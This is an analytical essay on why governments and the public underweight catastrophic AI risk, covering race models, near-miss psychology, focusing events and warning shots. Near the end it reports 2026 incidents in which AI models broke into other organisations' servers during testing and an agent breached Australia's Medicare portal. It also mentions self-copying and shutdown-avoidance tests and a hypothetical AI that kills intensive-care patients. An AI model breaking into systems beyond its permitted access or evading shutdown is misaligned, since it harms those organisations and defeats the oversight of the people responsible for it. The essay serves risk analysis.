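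Even if everyone judged the risk correctly, the threat of lawsuits would still deter too little. A company that expects to be sued for an ordinary accident has a reason to prevent it, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for early precautions than uncertainty is.

He also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern for dangers people have experienced. AI does not clearly fit this prediction, since many American voters seem to rate the chance of extinction from AI higher than the typical AI researcher does.

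The public's neglect of unlikely disasters can enter the calculations meant to correct it. In the same 2005 review, Wiener discusses the judge Richard Posner, who estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, counting the six billion people then alive and six billion of their descendants. Posner valued each life at only $50,000, on the premise that people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very unlikely event. American regulators used about $7 million per life, which would put the value of the six billion living people alone at $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's total. Posner chose a low value to show that precautions were worthwhile even then, but an agency that used it to set a budget would be rounding small risks down to zero, as the public does.

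Wiener warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, as when an attempt to deflect an asteroid makes the collision worse. Governments can similarly object that slowing AI down might let a less careful rival develop it first.

### How a race changes the choice

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. He argues that a larger shared catastrophe would not make either country more willing to wait. His model uses five quantities:

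- V, the value of a safe AGI
- π, the probability that the AGI is safe
- D, the harm that each country suffers if it is not
- I, the cost of deploying it
- S, the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second

The expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels when one subtracts the second from the first:

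advantage of deploying first = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The table gives an invented example in which V is 100, I is 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything (S = 0).

| Harm to each country | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second | Advantage of deploying first | Payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 0 |
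| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 | 0 |

In the last two rows, both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each prefers deploying first to coming second. Tan calls this the "suicide region". When the harm is 1,000, it covers every value of AGI between 12.5 and 262.5. Greater harm raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so countries race towards an expected loss over a wider range of values.

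The comparison depends on the probability of the harm but not on its size. In the example, the advantage of deploying first is 100π − 10, where π is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. This advantage falls from 70 to 40 if the chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 50%, and reaches zero only at 90%. A leader could therefore accept a very high estimate of the risk and still want to deploy first.

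### What would weaken the incentive to race?

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if one's own country waits. Suppose instead that the rival does so with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys. With S still at zero, the advantage of deploying over waiting becomes:

πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D

The size of the harm matters again if a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back (q = 0.9). Deploying is still better by 50 when the harm is 1,000, but waiting is better by 130 when the harm is 10,000. Racing makes sense only if the leader is sure enough that the rival will go ahead, and the certainty required rises with the harm.

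This may explain why an earlier model produced a more hopeful result. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at the research organisation RAND, found in 2025 that two countries could reliably cooperate if the AI risk outweighed the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way. His reply is reasonable if the rival is certain to continue, but his model cannot show what the rival intends.

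Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore gives each side more reason to hold back. Deterrence is the case where q is zero in the formula above.

The harm also cancels only if it is the same whichever country deploys the system. If an AI system did most of its damage in the country that released it, that country would have an extra reason to be cautious. Such concentrated damage seems more plausible for a containable disaster than for human extinction. Tan also assumes that coming second means losing almost everything. If the second country could remain secure and copy the technology a year later, S would be higher and the advantage of winning would be smaller.

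Different beliefs about safety can make the race worse. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. In its view, deploying first then has an extra benefit equal to 10% of the harm a catastrophe would cause, which is 100 if the harm is 1,000 and 1,000 if it is 10,000. The governments most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to win. Tan finds similar reasoning among the heads of leading AI companies, who justify racing by saying that others would be less careful. A government that thought its rival's AGI was safer would have a reason to wait.

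The model also gives reason to doubt that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would make countries slow down. If it convinced both governments only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, the advantage of deploying first would stay the same, and if each government thought its own systems were safer, that advantage would grow. Tan expects a warning shot to work only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs. He does not model the possibility that an accident both governments see would make each more confident that the other will hold back, which would lower q.

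One of Tan's proposals would require a developer to put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The forfeited sum would have to equal twice the harm to each country to produce the best joint outcome, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. Smaller sums would still help, but two rival states have no authority above them to collect the money. His other remedy is for the winner to share the prize with the loser. In the example with a harm of 1,000, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the value, and both countries would have to trust the winner to hand it over.

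The model shows what rational governments would do under its assumptions, not what real ones are doing. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers warned of disaster, but they might have done the same if their leaders had ignored or disbelieved the warnings.

### How could one tell the explanations apart?

A leader's actions don't always reveal how likely they think a catastrophe is. Phillips-Robins borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned probabilities even when they refuse to state any. For example, someone who takes the New York subway to work must think an attack that day is very unlikely. We can infer this because commuters would suffer in an attack and could avoid it by staying at home. The same inference fails for a leader in Tan's race, who would deploy whether the chance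 of catastrophe was 5% or 50%.

More informative evidence would come from situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Observation | If leaders misjudge the risk | If leaders follow incentives | If leaders sincerely think the risk is tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| They speak privately or after leaving office | As unconcerned as before | More worried than in public | As unconcerned as before |
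| Inspectors prove that the rival has stopped | Little change | More caution | Little change |
| Advisers present the same odds per century instead of per year | More concern | Little change | Little change |
| Strong new evidence of danger appears, without a vivid event | Little change | Beliefs change more than policy | Beliefs and policy both change |

These predictions are rough, because a leader can have several motives and people tend to believe what suits them. Public statements, including those American officials made about AI in 2026, are especially weak evidence, because a government that wants to win a race has a reason to play down the danger.

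Researchers can also compare politicians who face the same problem with different incentives. Esade's *The cost of pride* describes a study of governments in financial trouble. Re-elected governments were more reluctant to ask for help than newly elected ones, which could blame their predecessors. A similar study could compare how retiring legislators and those facing re-election vote on the same AI safety bill. If both groups gave similar estimates of the risk in a confidential survey, but the retiring legislators were more willing to support the bill, electoral incentives would be the more likely explanation. The study could not test the incentives created by an international race, because those affect both groups.

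## When does a small accident raise concern, and when does it lower it?

A warehouse owner whose building survives a small fire can easily imagine a bigger one, but may also conclude that the building is hard to burn down. Both reactions matter for AI because many people expect governments to take the risk of catastrophe seriously only after a lesser disaster. Some campaigners hope for one, which others find callous. That hope assumes people would treat the disaster as a warning rather than as reassurance.

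### What should a near miss change?

A near miss is evidence about how often trouble starts and about how often trouble, once started, ends in disaster. If the two are independent:

chance of disaster = chance that trouble starts × chance that trouble ends in disaster

A near miss should raise one's estimate of the first factor and lower that of the second. Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how these two changes balance. Suppose a chemical plant runs for ten years without trouble, and in the eleventh year a tank overheats but does not explode.

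| Record | Trouble next year | Trouble ends in disaster | Disaster next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quiet years | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 10 quiet years, then 1 year with a near miss | 15.4% | 33.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 quiet years, then 10 years with a near miss each | 50% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 quiet years, then 20 years with a near miss each | 65.6% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 quiet years | 3.1% | 50% | 1.6% |

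Laplace's rule again gives unrealistically high percentages, but the pattern makes sense. The first near miss should make the owners more worried, and a long series of near misses should slowly reassure them, though never as much as the same number of quiet years would.

Someone who already knows one of the factors learns only about the other. A safety engineer who knows that one overheated tank in 50 explodes should treat every near miss as bad news. A family on a hurricane coast knows that storms come often, so when one does no damage, they mostly learn that storms are survivable. The same kind of event can therefore reasonably alarm one person and reassure another.

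### The near-miss experiments

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) of Georgetown University asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. Only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were giving the manager credit for good luck.

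In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had people run a simulated Mars rover and choose between a riskier and a safer course. Everyone saw the same data about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier course.

In Dillon and Tinsley's analysis, people *felt* safer after reading about near misses but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against the simpler explanation that they had decided failure was less likely than the data implied, as the family on the hurricane coast might. A near miss may therefore reduce worry and precautions without changing belief, just as a frightening image may increase both.

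In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy, and later whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Some had a near miss in their past and others did not. According to a Newswise press release, *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people with a near miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. The specialists made the same choices as the public.

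Whether a near miss raises or lowers concern depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared near misses that people see as disasters that did not occur with those they see as disasters that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People can easily see a storm that leaves a street untouched as proof of resilience. If the same storm drops a tree on an empty car, they can see that someone might have died. The researchers studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. In all three settings, people took more risks after a resilient near miss, but signs of vulnerability counteracted this effect.

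A vulnerable near miss seems only to cancel the false reassurance. People who read about one took precautions about as often as people who read about no near miss. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a narrow escape will make the public more careful.

The researchers have not fully settled why people feel safer. Dillon attributes the effect to people expecting less serious consequences, not a less likely event. But in the earlier press release, Dillon suggested that people may come to see a lucky outcome as "more of a sure thing", which sounds like a change in judged probability. The difference affects what a warning should contain, because if people have forgotten how bad a disaster could be, describing the harm may help more than giving a statistic.

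### Near misses outside the laboratory

People in these experiments made hypothetical choices after reading short descriptions, and real near misses have produced more varied results. In 1996, South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. In a 1998 study that Dillon describes, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what residents decided to do.

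A near miss can even raise concern. The economists Daniel Hallstrom and Kerry Smith (2005) studied house prices in a Florida county that Hurricane Andrew had narrowly missed in 1992. Homes in the county's flood zones lost about 19% of their value relative to homes outside them. Buyers seem to have learned from Andrew what a hurricane could do, perhaps because they had seen the destruction elsewhere in the state.

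Other field evidence agrees with the experiments. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had suffered little damage in the earthquake tended to expect little from later shocks too.

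Whether an organisation learns from near misses depends partly on its leaders. In a study of flight anomalies in uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, reported by Design World, NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed important. Even airlines, which have an excellent safety record, may take an averted collision as proof that their systems work, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

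Tinsley also argues that organisations often fail to learn from the near misses that come before man-made disasters. That is probably true, but hindsight exaggerates how clear those warnings were, because investigators search for near misses only after a plant explodes. To show that near misses predict disasters, researchers would have to compare how often they occur at plants that later explode and at plants that never do.

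### Accidents as signals

People may also react strongly to an accident that harms almost nobody. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the public treats some accidents as signals about what else could go wrong. A train crash that kills dozens of people may cause little alarm outside the families involved, because people understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that experts do not have the technology under control.

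Slovic linked this signal value to how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it seems to them. People most dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Hazards seem most unfamiliar when they are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Advanced AI probably would too, so a small AI accident might have a high signal value.

Slovic's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which did no measurable harm to anyone's health. He thought no other accident had ever cost society so much. Regulators tightened their rules, reactors around the world ran at reduced capacity for a time, and public opposition grew.

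Three Mile Island probably gets too much of the blame. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that before the accident, American safety rules were already getting stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors. On this view, the accident reinforced an existing trend. People also interpreted it in opposite ways. Many members of the public saw a reactor go badly wrong, while the industry saw safety systems that kept nearly all the radiation inside.

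AI Impacts, a research group, lists other events that campaigners used to argue for controls on a technology. The table gives some of them, with the group's judgments of how harmful and relevant each was.

| Event | Harm | Relevance to the campaign | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Stricter rules, no new American reactors begun for decades |
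| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant in one region | High | A treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | High | Italy closed its reactors, two new international treaties |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Significant in one region | Low | Growing European opposition to genetically modified crops |
| Dolly the cloned sheep, 1997 | None | Low | Growing European opposition to genetically modified crops |
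| Covid-19 and the laboratory-leak theory, from 2019 | Significant worldwide | Unclear | No significant change in policy on virus research |

The response is not proportional to the harm. A sheep may have contributed to years of restrictions even though it hurt nobody. After a pandemic killed millions, there was little new control of the research that some people blamed for it. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification either, but it gave Europeans a reason to distrust what regulators told them about food.

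These cases cannot show how often an accident changes policy. AI Impacts was looking for events that had mattered, so forgotten accidents are mostly missing. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the accidents it did include, since campaigns against modified crops were under way anyway.

### How does an accident reach the political agenda?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers discover at about the same time. The definition includes the timing because officials normally know about a problem long before voters do and can manage it quietly. When everybody finds out together, groups that want change have an opportunity to push for it.

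In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An event's effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Hurricanes did great damage, but few groups campaigned for policies to reduce it, so Congress mostly discussed relief. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued over oil spill laws for more than a decade, and in 1990 it passed one that phased in double hulls for tankers.

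Focusing events help explain how an issue gains attention, but not whether the resulting law is good. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein were more worried about the quality of the law. Their article *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how concern about a danger can reinforce itself. People hear others talk about a risk, which makes examples of it easier to recall, so they think it more likely and talk about it too. Some sincerely rely on what others seem to know. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant.

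Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls that stood beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents, officials and the press began to describe it as a health disaster. The government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed an expensive law to clean up such sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm went far beyond the evidence of harm. Campaigners added to the alarm by publicising the most frightening claims. Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this "availability entrepreneurs".

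Small differences can decide whether a cascade starts. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who each join a riot once enough others have. The first person will riot alone, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead needs two others, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would think them completely different. If public concern about a risk spreads similarly, nobody can reliably predict which accident will trigger it.

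The same process can keep a serious danger from getting attention. People who worry about an unusual risk may stay silent because they expect to be laughed at, and then everyone overestimates how many others are unconcerned. An accident may change this without giving anyone new information about the danger. AI Impacts notes that some writers call such an event a "fire alarm" because it makes action socially acceptable.

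### SARS and a storm in the Alps

People sometimes remember an outbreak for many years and act on that memory. SARS, a coronavirus disease, infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them, mostly in East Asia. In *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou compared how quickly countries reacted to a new coronavirus in early 2020. In countries that had experienced SARS, people searched online for the new disease earlier, and governments acted sooner.

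SARS is the most encouraging case for anyone who hopes a limited disaster will lead to preparation for a larger one. It killed a tiny fraction of the number who later died of Covid-19, yet it seems to have influenced behaviour 17 years later. Flood insurance purchases, by contrast, return to their old level within about nine years of a flood.

The comparison has weaknesses. Countries that had SARS also tend to be close to China or to have many travellers from there, so they had good reason to act early in 2020 even if they had not remembered SARS. They may also have reacted faster because of institutions their governments set up after 2003, such as Hong Kong's Centre for Health Protection, which opened in 2004. Such institutions keep working after most people have stopped thinking about the outbreak, which may be why the effect lasted so long. COVID-19 also closely resembled SARS, so officials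 did not have to work out what the earlier outbreak implied.

Other disasters have led to much less preparation. Storm Vaia flattened forests across north-eastern Italy in October 2018. *Identification of maladaptive behavioural patterns in response to extreme weather events* surveyed people who had been through it. About 90% had taken at least one recommended precaution before the day of the storm, such as tying down loose objects, pruning trees or putting up temporary barriers, but only 31% took any in the months that followed.

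Some of them may have had nothing left to do, since a pruned tree doesn't need pruning again right away. Others may have felt that the danger had passed. People who reported more fear took more precautions, and the link was especially strong after the storm. This fits the near-miss experiments, in which people's precautions were more closely linked to their feelings than to how likely they thought the harm was. But a survey can't show that fear caused the precautions.

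Repeated experience doesn't necessarily help either. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years. Few made their homes more storm-proof or had flood insurance, and on average they did not think the risk from tropical storms was increasing. They seemed to think mainly about the latest storm or the next one.

### What would make an AI incident a warning shot?

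In 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. The table lists them alongside evidence from other hazards.

| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence from other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Past accidents say little about AI |
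| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | SARS came 17 years before Covid-19 |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Fear went with precautions after Storm Vaia, but Dolly the sheep harmed nobody |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Slovic found that accidents with unfamiliar technology alarm people more |
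| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, rightly or wrongly | Mad cow disease increased opposition to an unrelated technology |
| Causes backlash | People want to restrain AI, not invest more in it | Three Mile Island hardened opposition to nuclear power |
| Policy ready | Advocates have a workable response prepared | Congress acted quickly after *Exxon Valdez* |

The MIRI researchers doubt that the usual candidates would pass. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, it would certainly be visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. They still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. The pandemic could also create enthusiasm for AI, since governments would want it to help develop vaccines. Covid-19 itself killed an estimated 15 to 35 million people, and the researchers think that countries have done surprisingly little since then to prepare for another pandemic.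 (Before 2020, one might have said the same about many of the countries that had SARS, so it may be too early to judge.)

A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to link to AI. Two earlier attacks, neither of which involved AI agents, suggest that disruption of everyday life makes more of an impression than the technical seriousness of the attack. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline as a precaution. The attack did no physical damage, but it led to panic buying, queues at petrol stations and White House involvement.

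People already expect cyberattacks, so a slow increase in their number might never shock them. Companies can also argue that the best defence against AI hackers is more AI. The problem is worse with military uses. A drone that easily defeats human pilots might frighten generals, but they would most likely respond by ordering more drones.

The eight criteria are probably more useful for finding the weak points of a particular scenario than for estimating its chance of success as a warning shot. If all eight were necessary and independent, an event with an 80% chance of meeting each would have about a 17% chance (0.8^8) of meeting them all, so any single event would be unlikely to succeed. But the historical cases suggest that several of the criteria are helpful without being necessary. Dolly, for example, was not visceral in the usual sense and did not meet a strict test of relevance. The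 criteria also aren't independent, since an unexpected event is more likely to make an impression.

We also cannot tell from the criteria whether one event is enough. SARS, MERS (a related disease that caused a serious outbreak in South Korea in 2015) and Covid-19 may each have contributed to how governments handle epidemics. A series of smaller AI incidents could work the same way, or it could get people used to them.

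### A warning only to those who expect it?

Some writers reject the idea of waiting for a warning shot. They argue that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, because people would call it a disaster if it did. An AI system that tries to deceive its users and fails will look clumsy, or even funny. Engineers will patch the fault, the public will get used to such stories, and anyone who doubted the danger will say that no harm resulted. The people who see the failure as a warning shot will mostly be those who already believed that a more capable system would succeed at the same thing.

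One campaigner illustrates this with an imaginary disaster. An AI system that runs intensive care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them in different hospitals. One hospital reports a power failure and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some go on to debate whether doctors should have kept such ill patients alive.

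Bayes' theorem supports part of this objection. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the belief is true / chance of the event if it is false)

If a sceptic expects minor AI accidents whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, the ratio is close to 1 and an accident should hardly change the sceptic's mind. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI disagreements expected to react in roughly this way. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. An escalating series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people, or did over $10 billion of damage, would have raised their estimate only to 0.25%, which implies a ratio of about 2.5. They would have raised it to 1%, a ratio of about 10, if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

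A test result that hurt nobody would therefore have persuaded the sceptics more than a series of disasters. This may be because the test bears directly on whether AI could escape human control, while people can cause deadly accidents with many technologies that could never take over the world. The sceptics may also have expected governments to respond to the disasters, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. They might still have thought the disasters important, even though their estimate would have changed only slightly.

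The near-miss experiments also support the objection, since people given the same facts took different precautions depending on whether the description emphasised luck or resilience. But the experiments suggest that an explanation given at the time can influence people who had no theory beforehand. Some participants worked for NASA and knew the subject well, but the students probably had no firm views about spacecraft. Campaigners may not need to persuade the public before an incident if they can explain it clearly and quickly when it happens, though companies will be offering their own explanations at the same time.

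Mad cow disease and Dolly are harder to reconcile with the objection. Europeans turned against genetic modification after these events without needing a correct theory of it, so a backlash can happen without much understanding. Understanding may matter more for directing the backlash at the right target. People angry about AI after a disaster might demand a ban on chatbots in schools but no limits on developing dangerous systems.

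Even if an incident persuades nobody, it can give engineers a failure to study. Aviation authorities investigate crashes and can use what they find without public alarm. Some people see this as the main value of minor AI accidents. Learning from accidents works well when failures resemble each other and the worst one is survivable. An AI catastrophe might be the first failure of its kind, and if people had lost control of the system, they could not apply the lesson to the next one.

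### Would leaders act without a disaster?

A more hopeful view is that governments could act on AI without seeing a disaster first, and that reactors and oil tankers are the wrong comparison. Politicians could ignore those risks until something happened because an accident was very unlikely to kill them personally. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including presidents and their families. Once leaders understand this, the argument goes, they will treat it as they would treat a possible war. They could understand it in advance, as governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

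The nuclear comparison shows that leaders can take an unprecedented danger seriously, but not that they will respond with restraint. The American government reacted to the theoretical possibility of an atomic bomb by building one as fast as it could, because it feared that Germany would do so first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The model of a race between two countries would predict this if each leader is sure that the other will go ahead.

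Fear for their own lives may have influenced leaders more during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. It was a vulnerable near miss in Dillon's sense, since the people involved could not easily believe that the system had worked as intended. Within a year, the two governments had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The crisis made leaders more careful to avoid an accidental war, but it did not persuade them to give up their nuclear weapons, and the world's arsenals continued to grow until the 1980s.

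Leaders may also ignore a danger to themselves if it seems remote. Politicians can die in a pandemic like anyone else, yet most governments were badly prepared for one in 2020. The hopeful view therefore depends on leaders believing that an AI catastrophe is reasonably likely and could happen soon. Its supporters answer that leaders only need information, which experts can supply without anyone having to die, and that other effects of AI, such as job losses, could also create pressure to act. The SARS evidence gives some reason to think that experience prompts governments to act faster than information does. By late January 2020 every government could read the same reports from Wuhan, but the countries that had been through SARS tended to act first.

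## Have the AI incidents so far changed how the risk is weighed?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Other companies soon reported similar break-ins. In September industry insiders warned that AI could kill everyone, and CNN reported that false intelligence from an AI system had almost led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship. An AI catastrophe still has no precedent, but people now have examples of AI systems doing things that nobody intended. These events are a partial test of whether small incidents change how people weigh the larger danger.

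It is only a partial test because so much happened within a few weeks. Pollsters also asked much more about worry than about probability or action.

### What happened?

ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's break-in involved a combination of models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model still in internal testing. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident". Days later Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) cites a Reuters report of a fourth case at Anthropic, which the company disclosed in September.

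In June, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

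| Made public | What happened | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Unauthorised access |
| July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Unauthorised access |
| Early August | A Meta model got around another company's security | Unauthorised access |
| September | An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |
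| 18 September | The US military planned to intercept a ship in the spring because of a false AI-generated report | None reported |

A much deadlier event is missing from the table because AI's part in it is unclear. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the main failures were that people missed a note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems did not share information with each other. The Decoder adds that the military is supposed to fix these gaps with AI. The strike may therefore lead the military to rely on AI more, even if AI contributed to the deaths.

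People have also used AI to do harm deliberately. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a group sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In the July cases, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic say that their models acted on their own, so only those cases are directly relevant to whether people could lose control of AI.

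### How much should the break-ins change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If they think such break-ins were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the odds become 2 to 19 and their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If they think the break-ins were only 1.2 times as likely, it should rise to about 5.9%.

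There are good arguments for both figures. Models from three companies got past other organisations' security, which suggests the problem isn't one firm's carelessness. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also expected a test in which an AI escaped human control to move them more than a series of deadly accidents would, and the break-ins resemble such a test. On the other hand, ABC News reports that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Biddle compares these cases to a test in which humans launch a missile that then veers off course. On this view, the break-ins were alarming failures of a weapon-like tool, but they don't show that computers have intentions of their own.

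Someone who expected such break-ins whether the risk of catastrophe was high or low has no reason to change their estimate of that risk, so people who did not change theirs were not necessarily neglecting it.

### Why did some incidents take months to come out?

An incident can change people's minds only once they hear about it. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, and the public learned of the intelligence error several months after it happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) give part of the reason in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*: industries with a long history of managing serious hazards routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

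The laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly concern harm that has already occurred. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" involves at least one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

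Companies have between two and 15 days to report such an incident, depending on the harm. California's law is somewhat broader. Besides injuries and deaths, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. Deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The number of AI incidents counted in a year depends heavily on the definition used. Several of the 2026 break-ins might fall outside both definitions, since they happened during tests and caused no known injuries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would count them because it includes events that nearly caused harm.

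The cluster of reports in July and August may also make the problem look more sudden than it was. Anthropic disclosed its incident within days of OpenAI, and Meta followed soon afterwards. Companies may find it easier to admit a failure after a rival has. If that happened here, the break-ins may have been spread over a longer period than the disclosures.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

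*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) is CNN's account of the military incident. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran that spring, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Biddle adds that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and that the military was preparing to use force.

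The public evidence for this is limited. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reports that CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode. In October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reported that the account still lacked independent verification. (The headline misdates the incident, which happened in the spring.) The Pentagon responded the day CNN's story appeared by defending its "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

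In Dillon's terms, the Pentagon's response treats the incident as a resilient near miss, while Biddle treats it as a vulnerable one. Which is right depends on whether routine checks caught the error or someone happened to notice it. If the near-miss experiments are a guide, the Pentagon's description will make people less careful, and Biddle's will not make them more careful.

Biddle complains that almost nobody cared about this near miss, although it could have led to human extinction, while the technology industry was transfixed by vague stories about rogue AI. He has a point, since it is easier to explain how a clash between two nuclear powers could kill millions than how a chatbot could. But several more things would have had to go wrong for the near miss to cause extinction. To use invented numbers, if an interception had a 10% chance of starting a war, the war a 10% chance of becoming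 nuclear, and a nuclear war a 10% chance of causing extinction, the overall chance would have been 1 in 1,000, though a war that fell far short of extinction would still have been terrible.

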